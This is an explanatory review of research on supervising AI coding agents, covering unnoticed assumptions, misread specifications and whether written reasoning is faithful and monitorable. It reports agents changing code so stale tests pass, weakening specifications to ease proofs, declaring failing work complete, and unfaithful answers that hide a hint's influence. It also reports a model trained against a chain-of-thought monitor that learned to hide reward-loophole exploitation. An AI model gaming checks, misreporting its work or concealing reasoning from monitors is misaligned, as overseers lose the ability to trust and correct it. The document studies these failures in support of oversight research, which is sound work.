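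To catch an assumption the agent never noticed, the supervisor has to think of the alternative. One way is to list, before reading, what the answer depends on. For the aquarium, the list would include who is going, how old they are, where they live and which days they will visit. The supervisor can then check whether the agent got each item from the request, looked it up, or did neither.

Most people won't do this unprompted. In *Agentic Path Maps*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026) showed AI-generated data analyses to 48 people who knew some statistics but weren't experts. For one question, each participant saw a single analysis that was defensible but whose result lay at the extreme end of what other defensible analyses would have found. For another, they saw three or nine analyses based on different choices. When the researchers asked what they would try next, only six people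 named a specific alternative, such as a different statistical model. Another ten wanted to change something of that sort but didn't say what to change it to.

People relied less on extreme results when they could see the alternatives. The researchers measured how far each participant moved from their original belief towards the extreme result, on a scale from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting it completely). Seeing several analyses lowered the average by 0.28, but it took participants over two minutes longer and required more mental effort. They were judging statistical results, not an agent's reasoning. Still, a supervisor who reads a single line of reasoning is in a similar position to participants who didn't see the alternatives, because the text shows only the path the agent took and the supervisor has to imagine the others.

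A more capable agent wouldn't remove the problem. The same paper describes a teacher who asks an agent for the cost of taking 50 children to an aquarium, checks the price against the website and has the agent buy the tickets. The teacher then faces a surcharge at the entrance because the agent assumed that all the children were state residents. The price was correct for the request as written but not for this class, and only the teacher knew where the children lived.

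A supervisor who sees an agent label something "assumed" can't conclude that the agent will come back to it. In the engineering study, the agent labelled some items in its own setup as "assumed". When the researchers limited its questions to those items, it stopped asking unnecessary questions, but it didn't ask about the assumed items either, and it lost three results that it had otherwise got right.

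### Long sessions and the agent's own earlier work

Assumptions are harder to remove once other work depends on them. For *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) analysed 102 Reddit threads with 12,912 comments. One commenter described "scope drift over long sessions", in which the agent "starts building on its own previous assumptions" from one fix to the next.

An agent may make an assumption, write code that depends on it and report that the code works. The developer then notices a symptom and asks for a fix. By this point the assumption is in both the conversation and the code, where it looks like part of the design, so the agent changes something else. Each fix can be sensible in itself and still leave the assumption in place.

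Park and colleagues' observations of developers suggest why nobody catches these assumptions earlier. One developer said that a plan can't capture everything they intend, that the agent fills in some of the rest "by guessing", and that the guesses become visible only when the work is ready for review. Another read the agent's output for a while, did something else, then came back and stopped the agent if something looked badly wrong. By then, the agent could already have made several edits based on an assumption it made while the developer was away.

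Developers on Reddit described several ways to expose assumptions sooner. Some had the agent interview them before it started work. Others had two models write plans from similar prompts, since a disagreement can reveal a gap that neither plan mentions. One set up the software to run the most relevant test after every edit, so the agent would learn of a breakage "before it stacks three more edits on a broken base". These are individual accounts from threads the researchers picked because they contained a lot about supervision, so they don't show how often the problem occurs or how well the remedies work.

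### BOBA's chains of twenty requests

In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) measured what happens when an agent builds on its own unchecked work. They turned the histories of 140 open-source Python projects into 280 chains of 20 requests each and gave them to ten coding agents. Each request came in a fresh conversation, and the agent worked on the code it had left after the earlier requests. Hidden tests checked every result, but the agent never saw the test results.

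On average, the agents completed 95% of requests given individually and 51% of chains. A chain counted as complete if the final code passed all the tests, even if the agent had broken something along the way and later fixed it. Only 39% of attempts completed the whole chain without a failure.

Much of this drop comes from multiplying the chances of success on each request. An agent with a 95% chance of completing each of 20 independent requests will complete all 20 only about 36% of the time, even if no mistake affects later work. Better evidence on whether mistakes affect later work comes from experiments in which Cuadron and Gupta changed the code that a request started from.

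Agents did almost as well on their own code, once it had passed the tests, as on the human developers' code. The gap was less than four percentage points for every model. An undetected mistake in the code mattered much more. The researchers gave three models the same requests on the developers' code and on agent code that contained such a mistake. GPT-6 Astra's failure rate rose from 13.5% on the developers' code to 28.5% on the code with the mistake, and Kimi K3's rose from 5.6% to 25.0%. Claude Fable 5's rose from 13.1% to 21.8%, a difference that could be due to chance.

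The agents were poor at noticing these mistakes. They ran tests before nearly every submission, but requests failed almost as often after a clean test run (8.3%) as overall (8.6%). When agents reviewed finished code, half of which was wrong, they gave the right verdict 53% of the time. Seven of the ten models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code. The other three, all GPT models, were stricter but also rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code. The reviewers judged the code and not the reasoning behind it, so the experiment doesn't show whether reading the reasoning would have helped.

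One case the researchers traced in detail suggests that it might. An agent running GPT-5.6 had added three decorators to a project. A decorator is a label that a programmer attaches to a function to change how the program treats it, and each of these could turn a function into a command by itself. The next request was to make all three work together on one function. The agent considered whether anybody might rely on using them separately, saw in the project's history that they were brand new, and wrote, "There was no earlier decorator contract to preserve." It then changed two of them so that they no longer worked alone. All 41 application tests it could see passed, but two hidden tests from the previous request failed and kept failing for the rest of the chain.

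The agent's sentence is easy to find and looks well supported, since the agent had checked the history. But the history showed only that the decorators were new, not that they could safely stop working alone, which was a requirement of the previous request. The agent couldn't remember that request because each conversation started fresh. A supervisor who did remember it could have replied "keep each decorator working on its own". Cuadron and Gupta chose the case for its clarity, so it can't show how often agents write down the assumption that causes a failure.

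In their other traced case, Claude Fable 5 acted on an observation, but it was misleading. Two of the project's tests were failing, so the agent changed the code to make them pass, although its task was only to add a new function. The tests were out of date, and the change undid work done for two earlier requests.

Starting a new conversation doesn't remove a mistake that is already in the code. When Cuadron and Gupta restarted three models on the same faulty code, two failed the next request about as often as before and Fable 5 failed slightly more often. Outside correction helped more. When agents were told after each failed request only that verification had failed, and got one chance to repair their work, they completed 59% of chains instead of 51%. In a separate test with two models, one message naming the failing tests worked about as well as three bare messages. A specific correction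 would probably help more in the aquarium example too. Telling the agent that "a child's ticket costs $30" replaces its assumption with a fact, so it doesn't have to guess which assumption to drop, as it would after "that total looks wrong."

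## Catching a wrong reading of a specification or interface contract

The agent in BOBA that changed two decorators had misjudged what the rest of the project relied on. A component's contract is meant to specify this, but an agent can misread the contract.

### Preconditions, postconditions and invariants

A precondition must be true before anyone uses a component. A postcondition is what the component guarantees afterwards, as long as the precondition was true. An invariant stays true throughout. For a service that looks up a shop's orders, a precondition might be that the start time isn't later than the end time. A postcondition might be that the reply contains every order placed between those times, and an invariant might be that an order's time never changes.

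Some programming languages let developers write contracts that software can check. In Dafny, for example, "requires" introduces a precondition and "ensures" introduces a postcondition. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) discusses a Dafny contract for removing the front element of a list. It requires a list with at least one element, and it ensures that the result matches the original from the first element to the second-last. This contract is clear but wrong because it describes removing the last element.

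A contract can also be correct but guarantee less than a reader might expect. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) specifies a function that prints an operating system's internal messages. The caller may pass it at most seven values, and the contract guarantees that the function will send some text to the console. It doesn't guarantee which text, because the proof didn't need it.

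Most contracts are written in ordinary prose, which is easier to read than formal notation but also much easier to misread. Words like "between" and "preserving" are clear in typical cases but ambiguous in unusual ones. The detail that resolves the ambiguity may be in another document, or only in the code of the programs that use the component.

### Orders placed in the last second of the day

Suppose a company asks an agent to write a replacement for its old order service. The documentation's only line about dates is "returns orders between start and end". Every night, another program requests the day's orders for the accounts department, from 00:00:00 to 23:59:59. The service records order times in whole seconds.

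The old service included orders placed exactly at the end time. The agent treats the end time as excluded, so an order placed at 23:59:59 is missing from both that day's batch and the next day's, which starts one second later. A shop with 5,000 orders a day, spread evenly, would lose about 21 orders a year.

The agent's reading is understandable, because programmers often exclude the end of a range so that the next range can start exactly where the last one stopped. Excluding the end would have been right if the nightly program's range had run from midnight to midnight.

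| What the nightly program asks for | If the service includes the end | If the service excludes the end |
|---|---|---|
| 00:00:00 to 23:59:59 | Every order appears once | Orders at 23:59:59 are missing |
| 00:00:00 to 00:00:00 the next day | Orders at midnight appear twice | Every order appears once |

An agent might write in its visible reasoning, "For orders between start and end I'll use the usual half-open range, so placed_at >= start and placed_at < end." A supervisor who doesn't read code could easily overlook the missing equals sign, but they could ask what "half-open" means. The word "usual" also suggests that the agent is following a convention because the documentation didn't settle the question. The supervisor could then find out which programs call the service and what they send as the end time, and give the agent a short correction: "Include orders placed exactly at the end.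 The nightly job asks for everything up to 23:59:59."

Having the agent add this to the documentation is also worthwhile. Chen (2026) argues in *Towards Structured, State-Aware, and Execution-Grounded Reasoning for Software Engineering Agents* that coding agents keep no explicit record of the preconditions, postconditions and invariants they are working with. They reconstruct them from the conversation and can contradict their earlier conclusions.

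If nobody corrects the agent, its tests will probably share the mistake, as in the "active customers" example. The agent might write a test that creates one order at the start of the range, one in the middle and one exactly at the end, and checks that the service returns the first two. The test passes and looks thorough because it covers both boundaries. If somebody later corrects the code, the test will fail, and an agent that trusts the test may put the mistake back.

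### A real misreading in an agent's own words

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents*, describe an agent that abandoned a correct reading of its specification. The agent, running DeepSeek V4 Flash, was extending a Python library that turns raw data into structured records. When some fields of a record fail to convert, a method called "refine" should allow "fixing failed fields with new data while preserving structured fields". The agent first considered applying the new data only to the failed fields, as specified, but then decided to merge it with the whole original input, so a new value could overwrite a field that had converted properly.

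In its reasoning, the agent described this as "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable", then gave the requirement a looser meaning in a passage that began "I'll interpret as". The finished code failed two of 69 tests. A supervisor could have objected to that passage without knowing Python.

Wang and Zhang found that agents justify handling a requirement differently in four ways: they reinterpret it, decide that some situations won't arise, settle for a weaker version, or conclude that two requirements conflict. The researchers asked an agent running GPT-5.6-Luna, before it wrote any code, where it had made such choices. Across 113 tasks, it reported 90 choices in 61 tasks, and 36 were reinterpretations. Many such choices turn out to be harmless, so a reader should treat one as a reason to check the specification, not as proof of a mistake. Without any intervention, the agent completed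 47.1% of those 61 tasks and 40.9% of the others.

Asking the agent to review its own plan for mistakes barely helped, probably because it had already accepted its own reading. It completed 44.2% of tasks with the review and 43.4% without it. The figure rose to 49.6% when the question appeared to come from the task's writers, who might revise it, and the agent then had to check each choice it reported against the task description. These figures come from single runs, although the overall gain was similar across four. Wang and Zhang had invented the story about the writers, and told the agent so in the next message. A supervisor can actually revise the task, and so could honestly ask which sentences would have to change for the agent's design to be correct.

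### Why the agent's own tests agree with it

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how much a faulty program affects the tests that a model writes for it. They collected faulty programs from five language models, mostly small ones, and had the models write tests. Tests written after the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, while tests written independently of it detected 25%. Asking the models to reason step by step didn't seem to help. Both figures are low partly because the researchers chose to keep the faults hardest to find. Even so, hiding the code doesn't seem to be enough, since the independent tests still missed 75% of the faults. An agent that wrote its tests for the order service first would probably still expect the service to exclude the end.

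*TDD-Agent* (2026) studied an agent that writes tests and refines its code by running them. Most of the programs that failed the hidden tests had passed the agent's own. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in ten coding agents that each extended 73 software features in stages. When an agent's last test run passed, its work passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour 52.7% of the time. The rate for all stages was 50.4%, so a passing run barely predicted success on the hidden tests.

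Thorough tests didn't solve the problem. In 239 stages, the agent started from sound code, tested every acceptance criterion and passed its own tests, but still failed the hidden ones. Wrong logic or a misread specification caused 54.4% of these failures. The researchers examined the first failed expectation in a sample of 60. The specification stated the expected behaviour outright in 34 cases and implied it in another 12, while the other 14 depended on the existing code. Somebody comparing the agent's interpretation with the specification could therefore have caught many of these mistakes, if the interpretation had been visible.

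### Misreadings across 574 steps of coding work

*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on agents that work from written standards. Its benchmark has 69 tasks, each a chain of 5 to 15 requests on one codebase, with 574 steps in total. One task is to build an interpreter for version 5.1 of the Lua programming language and then upgrade it, version by version, to 5.5. The agent has two to four hours for each step and starts from the code it left behind. It is given or can look up the material that defines the correct behaviour, such as a published standard, and hidden tests check its work against the same material. A misreading is therefore usually a failure to follow a source available to the agent.

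Each of nine models attempted every task four times. Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest, passed 56.8% of steps but completed every step of a task in only 18.5% of attempts. Few failures came from running out of time, and only 12% of failed steps came within five minutes of the limit.

To find out why the agents stopped, the researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 label 2,157 final reports, with the name of the model that wrote each report and the step's result hidden. In 52% of failed steps, the agent had reported the work as complete and mentioned no failing check or missing requirement. In 26% it named a specific problem and stopped anyway, in 3% it cited the time limit, and in 19% it left no final report. Steps that an agent reported as complete with no shortcomings failed 57% of the time, compared with 65% for all steps.

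Agents typically stopped once the public tests or their own tests passed. A Claude Fable 5.1 agent building a web page layout engine passed every public test but got the size of floats wrong (floats are boxes, often pictures, that text flows around). Only two public tests covered float layout, compared with 22 hidden ones. An agent's own tests "encode its own reading of the specification", as Zeng and colleagues put it, so they pass even when that reading is wrong.

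The clearest case concerns IMAP, a standard that mail programs use to manage messages on a server. Its MOVE command transfers messages to another mailbox. *RFC 6851* (Gulbrandsen and Freed, 2013) defines the command's arguments as the set of messages followed by the name of the mailbox. An agent running Qwen 3.8 Max had this document in its workspace but reversed the two arguments to match a test it had written itself. A mail program that followed the standard would then send a message number where the server expected a mailbox name.

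A supervisor could notice an agent changing its code to pass its own test, and ask which of the two agreed with the standard, even though they probably wouldn't remember the order of the arguments. Zeng and colleagues report that many failed sessions contained evidence of the mistake. In one, an agent got "not a number" where the documentation specified zero, accepted the result because it matched the older code, and stopped with more than three hours left.

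Agents that succeeded at the same steps differed from those that failed mainly in what they checked their work against. On a task to implement TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, a successful Claude Opus 5.5 agent built a separate suite of conformance tests and fixed the bugs it found. A Gemini 4 Argon agent that failed had tested only against OpenSSL, a widely used implementation. OpenSSL is independent of the agent, but ordinary connections to it exercise only part of the standard.

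In another task, two agents made the same unrequested upgrade to a library, which changed how the application handled two web requests. The agent that succeeded compared its version with the original application, noticed the difference and undid the upgrade. Similarly, sending a year of the nightly program's requests to the old and new order services and comparing the replies would reveal the missing orders, even if nobody had thought of the boundary. These are selected cases, though, and the researchers didn't test how many failures an independent comparison would have prevented.

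### A correct proof of the wrong specification

Unlike testing, formal verification proves that a program meets its specification for every possible input, but it can't prove that the specification is right. Amster and colleagues give the example of a sorting program whose specification requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list would satisfy that specification.

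Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, reports a similar problem in security software that AI agents wrote and verified. SSH, a protocol for secure remote login, derives its encryption keys from several values in a fixed order, and an agent swapped two of them. Every proof still succeeded because those for this component covered only errors such as reading outside an array. The connection also seemed to start normally, but the first encrypted message failed against OpenSSH, an independent implementation, which revealed the mistake. Philipp concludes that the human's main duty is to check the specification against the standard.

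People find this difficult too. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), Sosso, Arora and Spitters used AI agents to audit a benchmark for verified code and found arguably wrong reference specifications in 80 of its 161 entries.

Amster and colleagues' tool makes the comparison easier. One model translates the contract into plain English without seeing the original requirement, and a second model compares the translation with the requirement. The requirement is hidden from the first model because a model that has just read "remove the front element" tends to interpret the contract as doing so. Across four formal languages, this method scored 4.2 to 6.0 percentage points higher than a single model that saw both texts and had the same guidance. The score averages accuracy on matching and mismatched pairs, and most of the gain came from fewer false alarms.

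### Hidden assumptions in the xv6 project

Kaashoek and Zeldovich supervised a much larger proof, using Claude Code agents to verify xv6, a small operating system kernel with 6,657 lines of code. In 102 days, the project produced about 1.6 million lines of proof and uncovered 11 bugs in xv6. The researchers didn't have to read the proofs, because a program called Rocq checked them. They could also be less strict about the specifications of individual functions, since conflicts between these would stop Rocq from accepting the main theorem. But they had to make sure the theorem meant what they wanted.

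While working, the agents made implicit assumptions about the goal, the intended behaviour of the code, and the constraints on specifications and proofs. Kaashoek and Zeldovich judged that they could not feasibly review all of these assumptions, especially when one agent coordinated many others. A bad assumption could stop the agents from finishing a proof, often with no clear sign of why. The researchers' instructions were already about three times as long as their paper, so adding more detail at the start was unlikely to prevent every misunderstanding.

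They therefore had each agent write a status document when it finished or got stuck, and started a fresh agent from that document and the project's notes. Before the new agent continued, they asked it to explain the state of the project, the remaining problems and its plan. Its explanation often revealed assumptions that had been blocking a proof. This probably works for the same reason as the blind translation in *claimcheck*. The fresh agent has to explain the work from what is written down, and the supervisor can compare a short explanation with their intentions more easily than a long trace.

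The researchers found the most serious gap near the end, when they asked an agent to confirm that every part of the project was complete. They expected it to say yes, but it replied that crash safety was unfinished. The existing theorem assumed that the computer restarted with a fresh copy of the original disk after every crash, so it guaranteed nothing about the files on the disk at the time of the crash. One of many bullet points in a project document mentioned this, but the researchers hadn't read the whole document.

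Fresh agents still inherit whatever is in the code. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found it much harder to get agents to revise existing specifications than to write new ones. Early in the project, when a function's specification and proof shared a file, agents sometimes weakened the specification to make the proof easier. Putting the two in separate files made it clearer which files the agents were allowed to change. These observations come from one team, which didn't count how many assumptions each practice revealed.

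### What reading adds to tests and proofs

For the order service, each kind of check compares different things.

| Check | What it compares | Would it reveal the missing orders? |
|---|---|---|
| A test based on the agent's reading | The code and the agent's reading, for a few inputs | No |
| A proof based on the agent's reading | The code and the agent's reading, for every input | No |
| A comparison with the old service | The behaviour of the new code and the old code | Yes, if the data include an order at 23:59:59 |
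| Reading the agent's reasoning | The agent's reading and what the supervisor knows | Yes, if the sentence is visible and the supervisor knows or looks up what the nightly program asks for |

Reading the reasoning can therefore catch a mistake that the code shares with its tests or formal specification. It can also suggest a useful test, as with the customer export. Here, the test would include an order at 23:59:59, and its expected result would have to come from what the nightly program requires.

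Reading an agent's reasoning can't tell a supervisor which interpretation is correct. *Intent Formalization* (2026) argues that only the user can ultimately judge whether a specification is correct. For an established protocol, the published standard can settle many details, but someone still has to look them up. A second AI reviewer may not know the answer either. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports that in small experiments with planted bugs, models reliably caught classic boundary errors but missed a medical coding rule. In a case about aircraft fuel reserves, they confidently endorsed the wrong convention. A reviewer might well approve the new order service too, because its code follows a common convention and the problem is visible only in the nightly program.

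The supervisor still needs tests or proofs to check the code. Proofs cover far more cases than a person could check, and some errors are hard to see in text. Even if the SSH agent's reasoning had listed the values in the order it used, a reader would have had to compare the list with the standard item by item to find the mistake, whereas the failed connection to OpenSSH revealed a problem at the first encrypted message.

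## Whether the written reasoning reflects what drives the agent

A supervisor who reads "the usual half-open range" and asks what it means assumes that the phrase is connected to the code the agent writes next. But the phrase could be a tidy explanation for a choice the model made for some other reason, or the text might never mention the choice. Researchers have tried to measure how often this happens, mostly with questions whose answers they can check.

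### Faithful, legible and monitorable text

Reasoning can be faithful to what produced the agent's answer, monitorable by its reader, and legible, meaning that the reader can follow it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) lists mistakes among what monitoring may need to detect, so monitorability covers honest misunderstandings as well as misconduct.

Text can have one of these properties without the others. For example, the manager who asked for a list of active customers meant those who pay, but the agent might define "active" by logins only because the first table it opened had a column of login dates.

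| What the agent writes | Does it give the real cause? | Can the manager follow it? | Can the manager spot the mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'll export the active customers." | No, it gives no cause | Yes | No |
| "Logins show who values the product, so active means logged in this year." | No, the reason is invented | Yes | Yes |
| "First table has last_login_ts, so filter last_login_ts >= 2026-01-01." | Yes | Not without reading code | Probably not |

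The manager can still catch the mistake despite the invented reason about who values the product, because the same sentence states the definition. To correct a misunderstanding, a supervisor mainly needs to know what the agent has decided. The faithfulness of the written reasoning matters more to someone who wants to know why the agent decided it, perhaps to prevent the same mistake next time.

Researchers also measure these properties differently. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) scores legibility by a text's length, repetition and changes of direction, and by whether a weaker model can continue the reasoning from partway through. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, a language model rates each chain of thought from 0 to 4 for legibility and for coverage, meaning whether it contains all the reasoning needed to reach the output. The monitorability score is the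 geometric mean of the two ratings. If coverage is rated 4, a legibility rating of 1 gives a score of 2, and a legibility rating of 0 gives a score of 0.

A monitor can perform well without showing that the reasoning it reads is faithful. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave models misleading hints, and their monitor correctly separated the answers that had changed from those that hadn't. But a simple rule that looked only at the final answer did just as well, so the monitor's success didn't show that the reasoning was faithful, or even that reading it had helped.

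### The argument that an honest agent has nothing to hide

There is reason to expect that supervisors will find honest mistakes in visible reasoning more often than bad intent. An agent that misreads a request doesn't know that it has, so it has no motive to hide the misreading. It should be as likely to write down the mistaken part of its thinking as any other part, whereas an agent that meant to cheat would have a reason to leave the cheating out.

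OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* gives the argument some support, reporting that monitoring chains of thought for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. If reading the reasoning works when an agent might want to hide something, it should work at least as well when the agent doesn't, although an agent can leave something out without wanting to hide it.

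The most serious objection is that an agent won't write down an assumption it hasn't noticed, as when the aquarium agent never considered resident prices. Bad intent may be easier to find than an unnoticed assumption, because an agent that plans to cheat has to work out how, and it probably needs to write down a long plan.

A summary can also omit a misreading that the agent wrote down. Li and colleagues point out that a summary may remove hedging, backtracking and self-correction, and make the reasoning seem more coherent than it was. This is a particular problem for supervisors who look for words like "assuming" or "usual". For example, "Active probably means logged in, though it could mean paying" might become "The agent identified active customers by login date", which keeps the definition but loses the doubt and the alternative. Li and colleagues didn't measure how often summaries do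 this.

Finally, a mistake can be fully visible in the written reasoning and still sound right. Li and colleagues had a jury of three language models judge written analyses of possible security flaws. The jury saw the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer, yet it labelled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. It unanimously accepted one analysis that claimed hidden null characters in a piece of text would make a program reserve too little memory. An independent expert with the same materials rejected that claim, because the functions that measure and copy the text all stop at the same null character. A careful human can do better than this jury, but many supervisors would lack the expert's knowledge of those functions.

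### Young's planted-hint experiment

To test whether reasoning mentions what influenced an answer, researchers need to know what the influence was, and one way to know is to plant it. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, gave 12 open-weight models 498 multiple-choice questions from two standard exams, MMLU and GPQA, and added a hint pointing to a wrong answer. The six kinds of hint included a professor's opinion, a previous answer, a visual pattern and an answer supposedly taken from a database without authorization.

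Of about 35,000 responses, Young kept the 10,506 in which the model chose the wrong answer the hint suggested. A program then searched the model's reasoning and its visible answer separately for words connected with the hint, such as "professor" or "unauthorized".

| Where the hint-related words appeared | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| In both the reasoning and the answer | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| Only in the reasoning | 5,820 | 55.4% |
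| Only in the answer | 48 | 0.5% |
| In neither | 1,236 | 11.8% |

A relevant word appeared in the reasoning in about 88% of cases and in the answer in about 33%, so someone who read only the answers would have missed most of the evidence. The share of cases with the evidence only in the reasoning ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash.

One question asked what percentage of Americans consider it very important to have media free of government censorship. The hint was a claim that unauthorized access to the answer key had shown the answer to be B. GPT-OSS-120B repeated this claim in its reasoning but answered only "B", while DeepSeek-R1 told the user that its answer came from the hint. Young read more than 60 cases and found that most of the omissions in the least transparent models were single-letter answers like GPT-OSS-120B's. A single letter can't mention the hint,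 so the 55.4% partly reflects how short the answers were.

A few answers were more misleading. On a question about diabetic patients with catheters, DeepSeek-R1 supported B in its reasoning but answered D, as the hint suggested. It justified D with an explanation about diluted urine that hadn't appeared in its reasoning. A reader who saw only the answer would have had no sign that a hint was involved.

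Young didn't set out to test the argument that models mention influences more readily when they have nothing to hide, but the different hints allow a rough test, and they show that innocent influences can still go unmentioned quite often. Models left the professor's opinion out of both their reasoning and their visible answers in only 2.4% of cases, compared with about 17% for the unauthorized answers. But they left out the visual pattern, which is also innocent, in about 38% of cases. They also mentioned the previous answer in their reasoning but omitted it from their visible answers 72.2% of the time, more often than with the unauthorized answers (62.7%).

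This comparison is only suggestive. There were just 186 cases with a visual pattern, and each kind of hint had its own word list. Words like "source" and "consistent" can appear without referring to the hint, and a keyword search misses paraphrases. Young's method also counted a case even if the model would have chosen the same wrong answer without a hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) avoided that problem by counting only cases where a model switched to the hinted answer. It argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint.

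The figure of 88% is probably too optimistic for a supervisor, for two reasons. A model can quote a planted hint because it is in the prompt, but an unnoticed assumption isn't written anywhere. Young could also read the raw reasoning of open-weight models, whereas users of hosted Claude, GPT and Gemini models see at most a summary.

### Judged and measured importance of reasoning steps

A supervisor with limited time would like to read only the steps that determined the result. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), Du, Hoyle and colleagues tested whether a reader can identify those steps from the text.

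Researchers had small Qwen3 models solve maths problems and divided the reasoning into steps. After each step, they made the model continue from that point 50 times and counted how often it reached its original final answer. They measured a step's importance by how much adding it changed the probability of reaching that answer. In one geometry solution, two steps began with "Alternatively, maybe" and considered whether there was an error. One made no difference, but in the other the model found a wrong sign in a coordinate, which raised the probability from about 52% to 94%.

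Du and colleagues called a step consequential if they were at least 95% confident that it had changed the probability by more than 10 percentage points. In their main test, only 1.8% of steps qualified. Language models asked to identify these steps did better than chance but far worse than the measurements would have allowed. Specially trained models did better, mainly when the final answer was wrong. In those cases, 55% to 60% of the steps they ranked in the top 0.5% were consequential, compared with only 8% to 16% when the answer was right.

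A supervisor who picks out the line that seems to have decided the answer may therefore be wrong, though the study used only models as readers and only reasoning about maths. When the smallest model answered wrongly with its thinking mode on, it was already likely to give that answer at the first step in only 12.4% of cases. In 59%, it drifted towards the wrong answer gradually, which would give a reader some time to notice the mistake.

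This measure of importance can be low, though, for a step that a supervisor needs to see. Suppose the agent would read "active" as "logged in" every time it tried the task. Writing the definition down would have an importance of zero, because every continuation would use logins anyway. Yet that line would be the most useful one in the trace for the manager. The findings of Du and colleagues are a good reason to distrust one's sense of what drove the agent, but a weaker reason to ignore what it says it will do.

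### When reasoning tells a reader something about the output

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, give a mathematical condition that reasoning has to meet before it can help a reader. Let X be the prompt, Z the written reasoning and O the output. Reading Z can improve on what the prompt alone reveals only if

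I(Z;O|X) > 0.

The left-hand side is the conditional mutual information between the reasoning and the output. It measures how much reading the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output for someone who already knows the prompt.

Suppose the agent gets the prompt "Export our active customers" many times, and defines "active" by logins in half of its runs and by payment in the other half. If we ignore everything else about the output, the manager has one bit of uncertainty before reading, the same as for a coin toss.

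| What the reasoning contains | Uncertainty after reading | I(Z;O\|X) | Manager's best chance of guessing the definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "I'll export the active customers" | 1 bit | 0 bits | 50% |
| The definition the agent will use | 0 bits | 1 bit | 100% |

In the first case, the text is accurate and easy to read, but it is the same whatever the agent does, so a supervisor learns nothing about the agent's actions by reading it.

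The condition is necessary but not sufficient. If the agent also chooses at random between two file formats, and its reasoning mentions only the format, the reasoning carries one bit about the output but still none about the definition. Anwar and colleagues show that the improvement in the reader's accuracy can't exceed √(2·I(Y;Z|X)), where Y is the property the reader cares about (here, the definition) and information is measured in nats (one bit is about 0.69 nats). If the reasoning carries 0.005 nats about the definition, even a perfect reader can improve by at most 10 percentage points. With a full bit, the limit exceeds 100 percentage points, so it doesn't rule out anything.

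The condition can hold even if the reasoning is unfaithful and only explains a choice after the fact, so the invented explanation about logins could still help the manager.

Real readers do worse than perfect ones, and Anwar and colleagues divide the shortfall into two parts. An information gap occurs when the reader can't work out from the reasoning what the agent will do, as when a manager is shown a database filter. An elicitation error occurs when the reader fails to recognise the problem, even though they could know exactly what the output will be. For example, a manager may understand that the list is based on logins but never ask whether those are the people who will pay the new price. Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation errors to account for most of the shortfall when current language models are the monitors. The same may be true of people, since they usually understand a phrase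 like "logged in this year".

### Necessary reasoning that leaves out an influence

Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) show in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* that a model's written reasoning can be unreliable even when the model can't do the task without it. The model may need written reasoning to reach the answer but not to take a particular fact into account. In their example, a model diagnosing a patient has to convert laboratory values into familiar units, which requires written steps, but it can then take the patient's age into account in a single pass, without writing anything about it.

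The researchers ran models on difficult problems with and without a given fact in the prompt. Suppose a model gives the correct diagnosis 50% of the time when it knows the patient's sex and 40% when it doesn't. Then at least a fifth of the correct diagnoses in the first group (10 out of every 50) must have depended on that fact. If the reasoning mentions the fact's influence in only 2% of those correct diagnoses, it reveals at most a tenth of the cases in which the fact mattered. To make sure the reasoning was necessary, the researchers also looked at cases where the model gave the answer less than 1% of the time without reasoning.

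On a hard medical diagnosis task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct responses for which reasoning was necessary, and a clinical attribute influenced at least 24%. These influences almost never appeared in the written reasoning. Training may have discouraged the models from mentioning a patient's sex, but there is no obvious reason for them to omit a clinical attribute. This is better evidence against relying on the nothing-to-hide argument than Young's comparison of hints, because both facts about the patient were an ordinary part of the task and the researchers measured their influence.

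Their method applies to many responses together and can't show that a fact influenced any particular response. It also tests whether the text explains why a model gave its answer, which is harder than stating what the model is about to do. Bürger and colleagues suspect that reasoning becomes monitorable when a model has to spend many consecutive steps on the matter. An agent might need that many steps to compare two possible meanings of "active", but not to adopt the first one.

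### How training changes what models write

Training affects what models write down, sometimes in ways the developer doesn't want. Anwar and colleagues trained a small model on hard maths problems with a loophole that gave any negative answer the same reward as a correct one. They also rewarded the model when a monitor found no sign of the loophole in its written reasoning. The model learned to write reasoning that looked genuine while still exploiting the loophole. Similarly, if a developer penalized phrases like "I'll just assume", a model could presumably stop writing them but keep making the assumptions.

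The same researchers found that reasoning can become less revealing even when training puts no direct pressure on it. In March 2026 OpenAI still described models' reasoning as generally easy to monitor. But by November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) had concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. It measured how much models can do without written reasoning and how well they can control what their reasoning contains. Better prediction of text in early training and some changes in architecture increased what models could do without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase their control over its content. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect.

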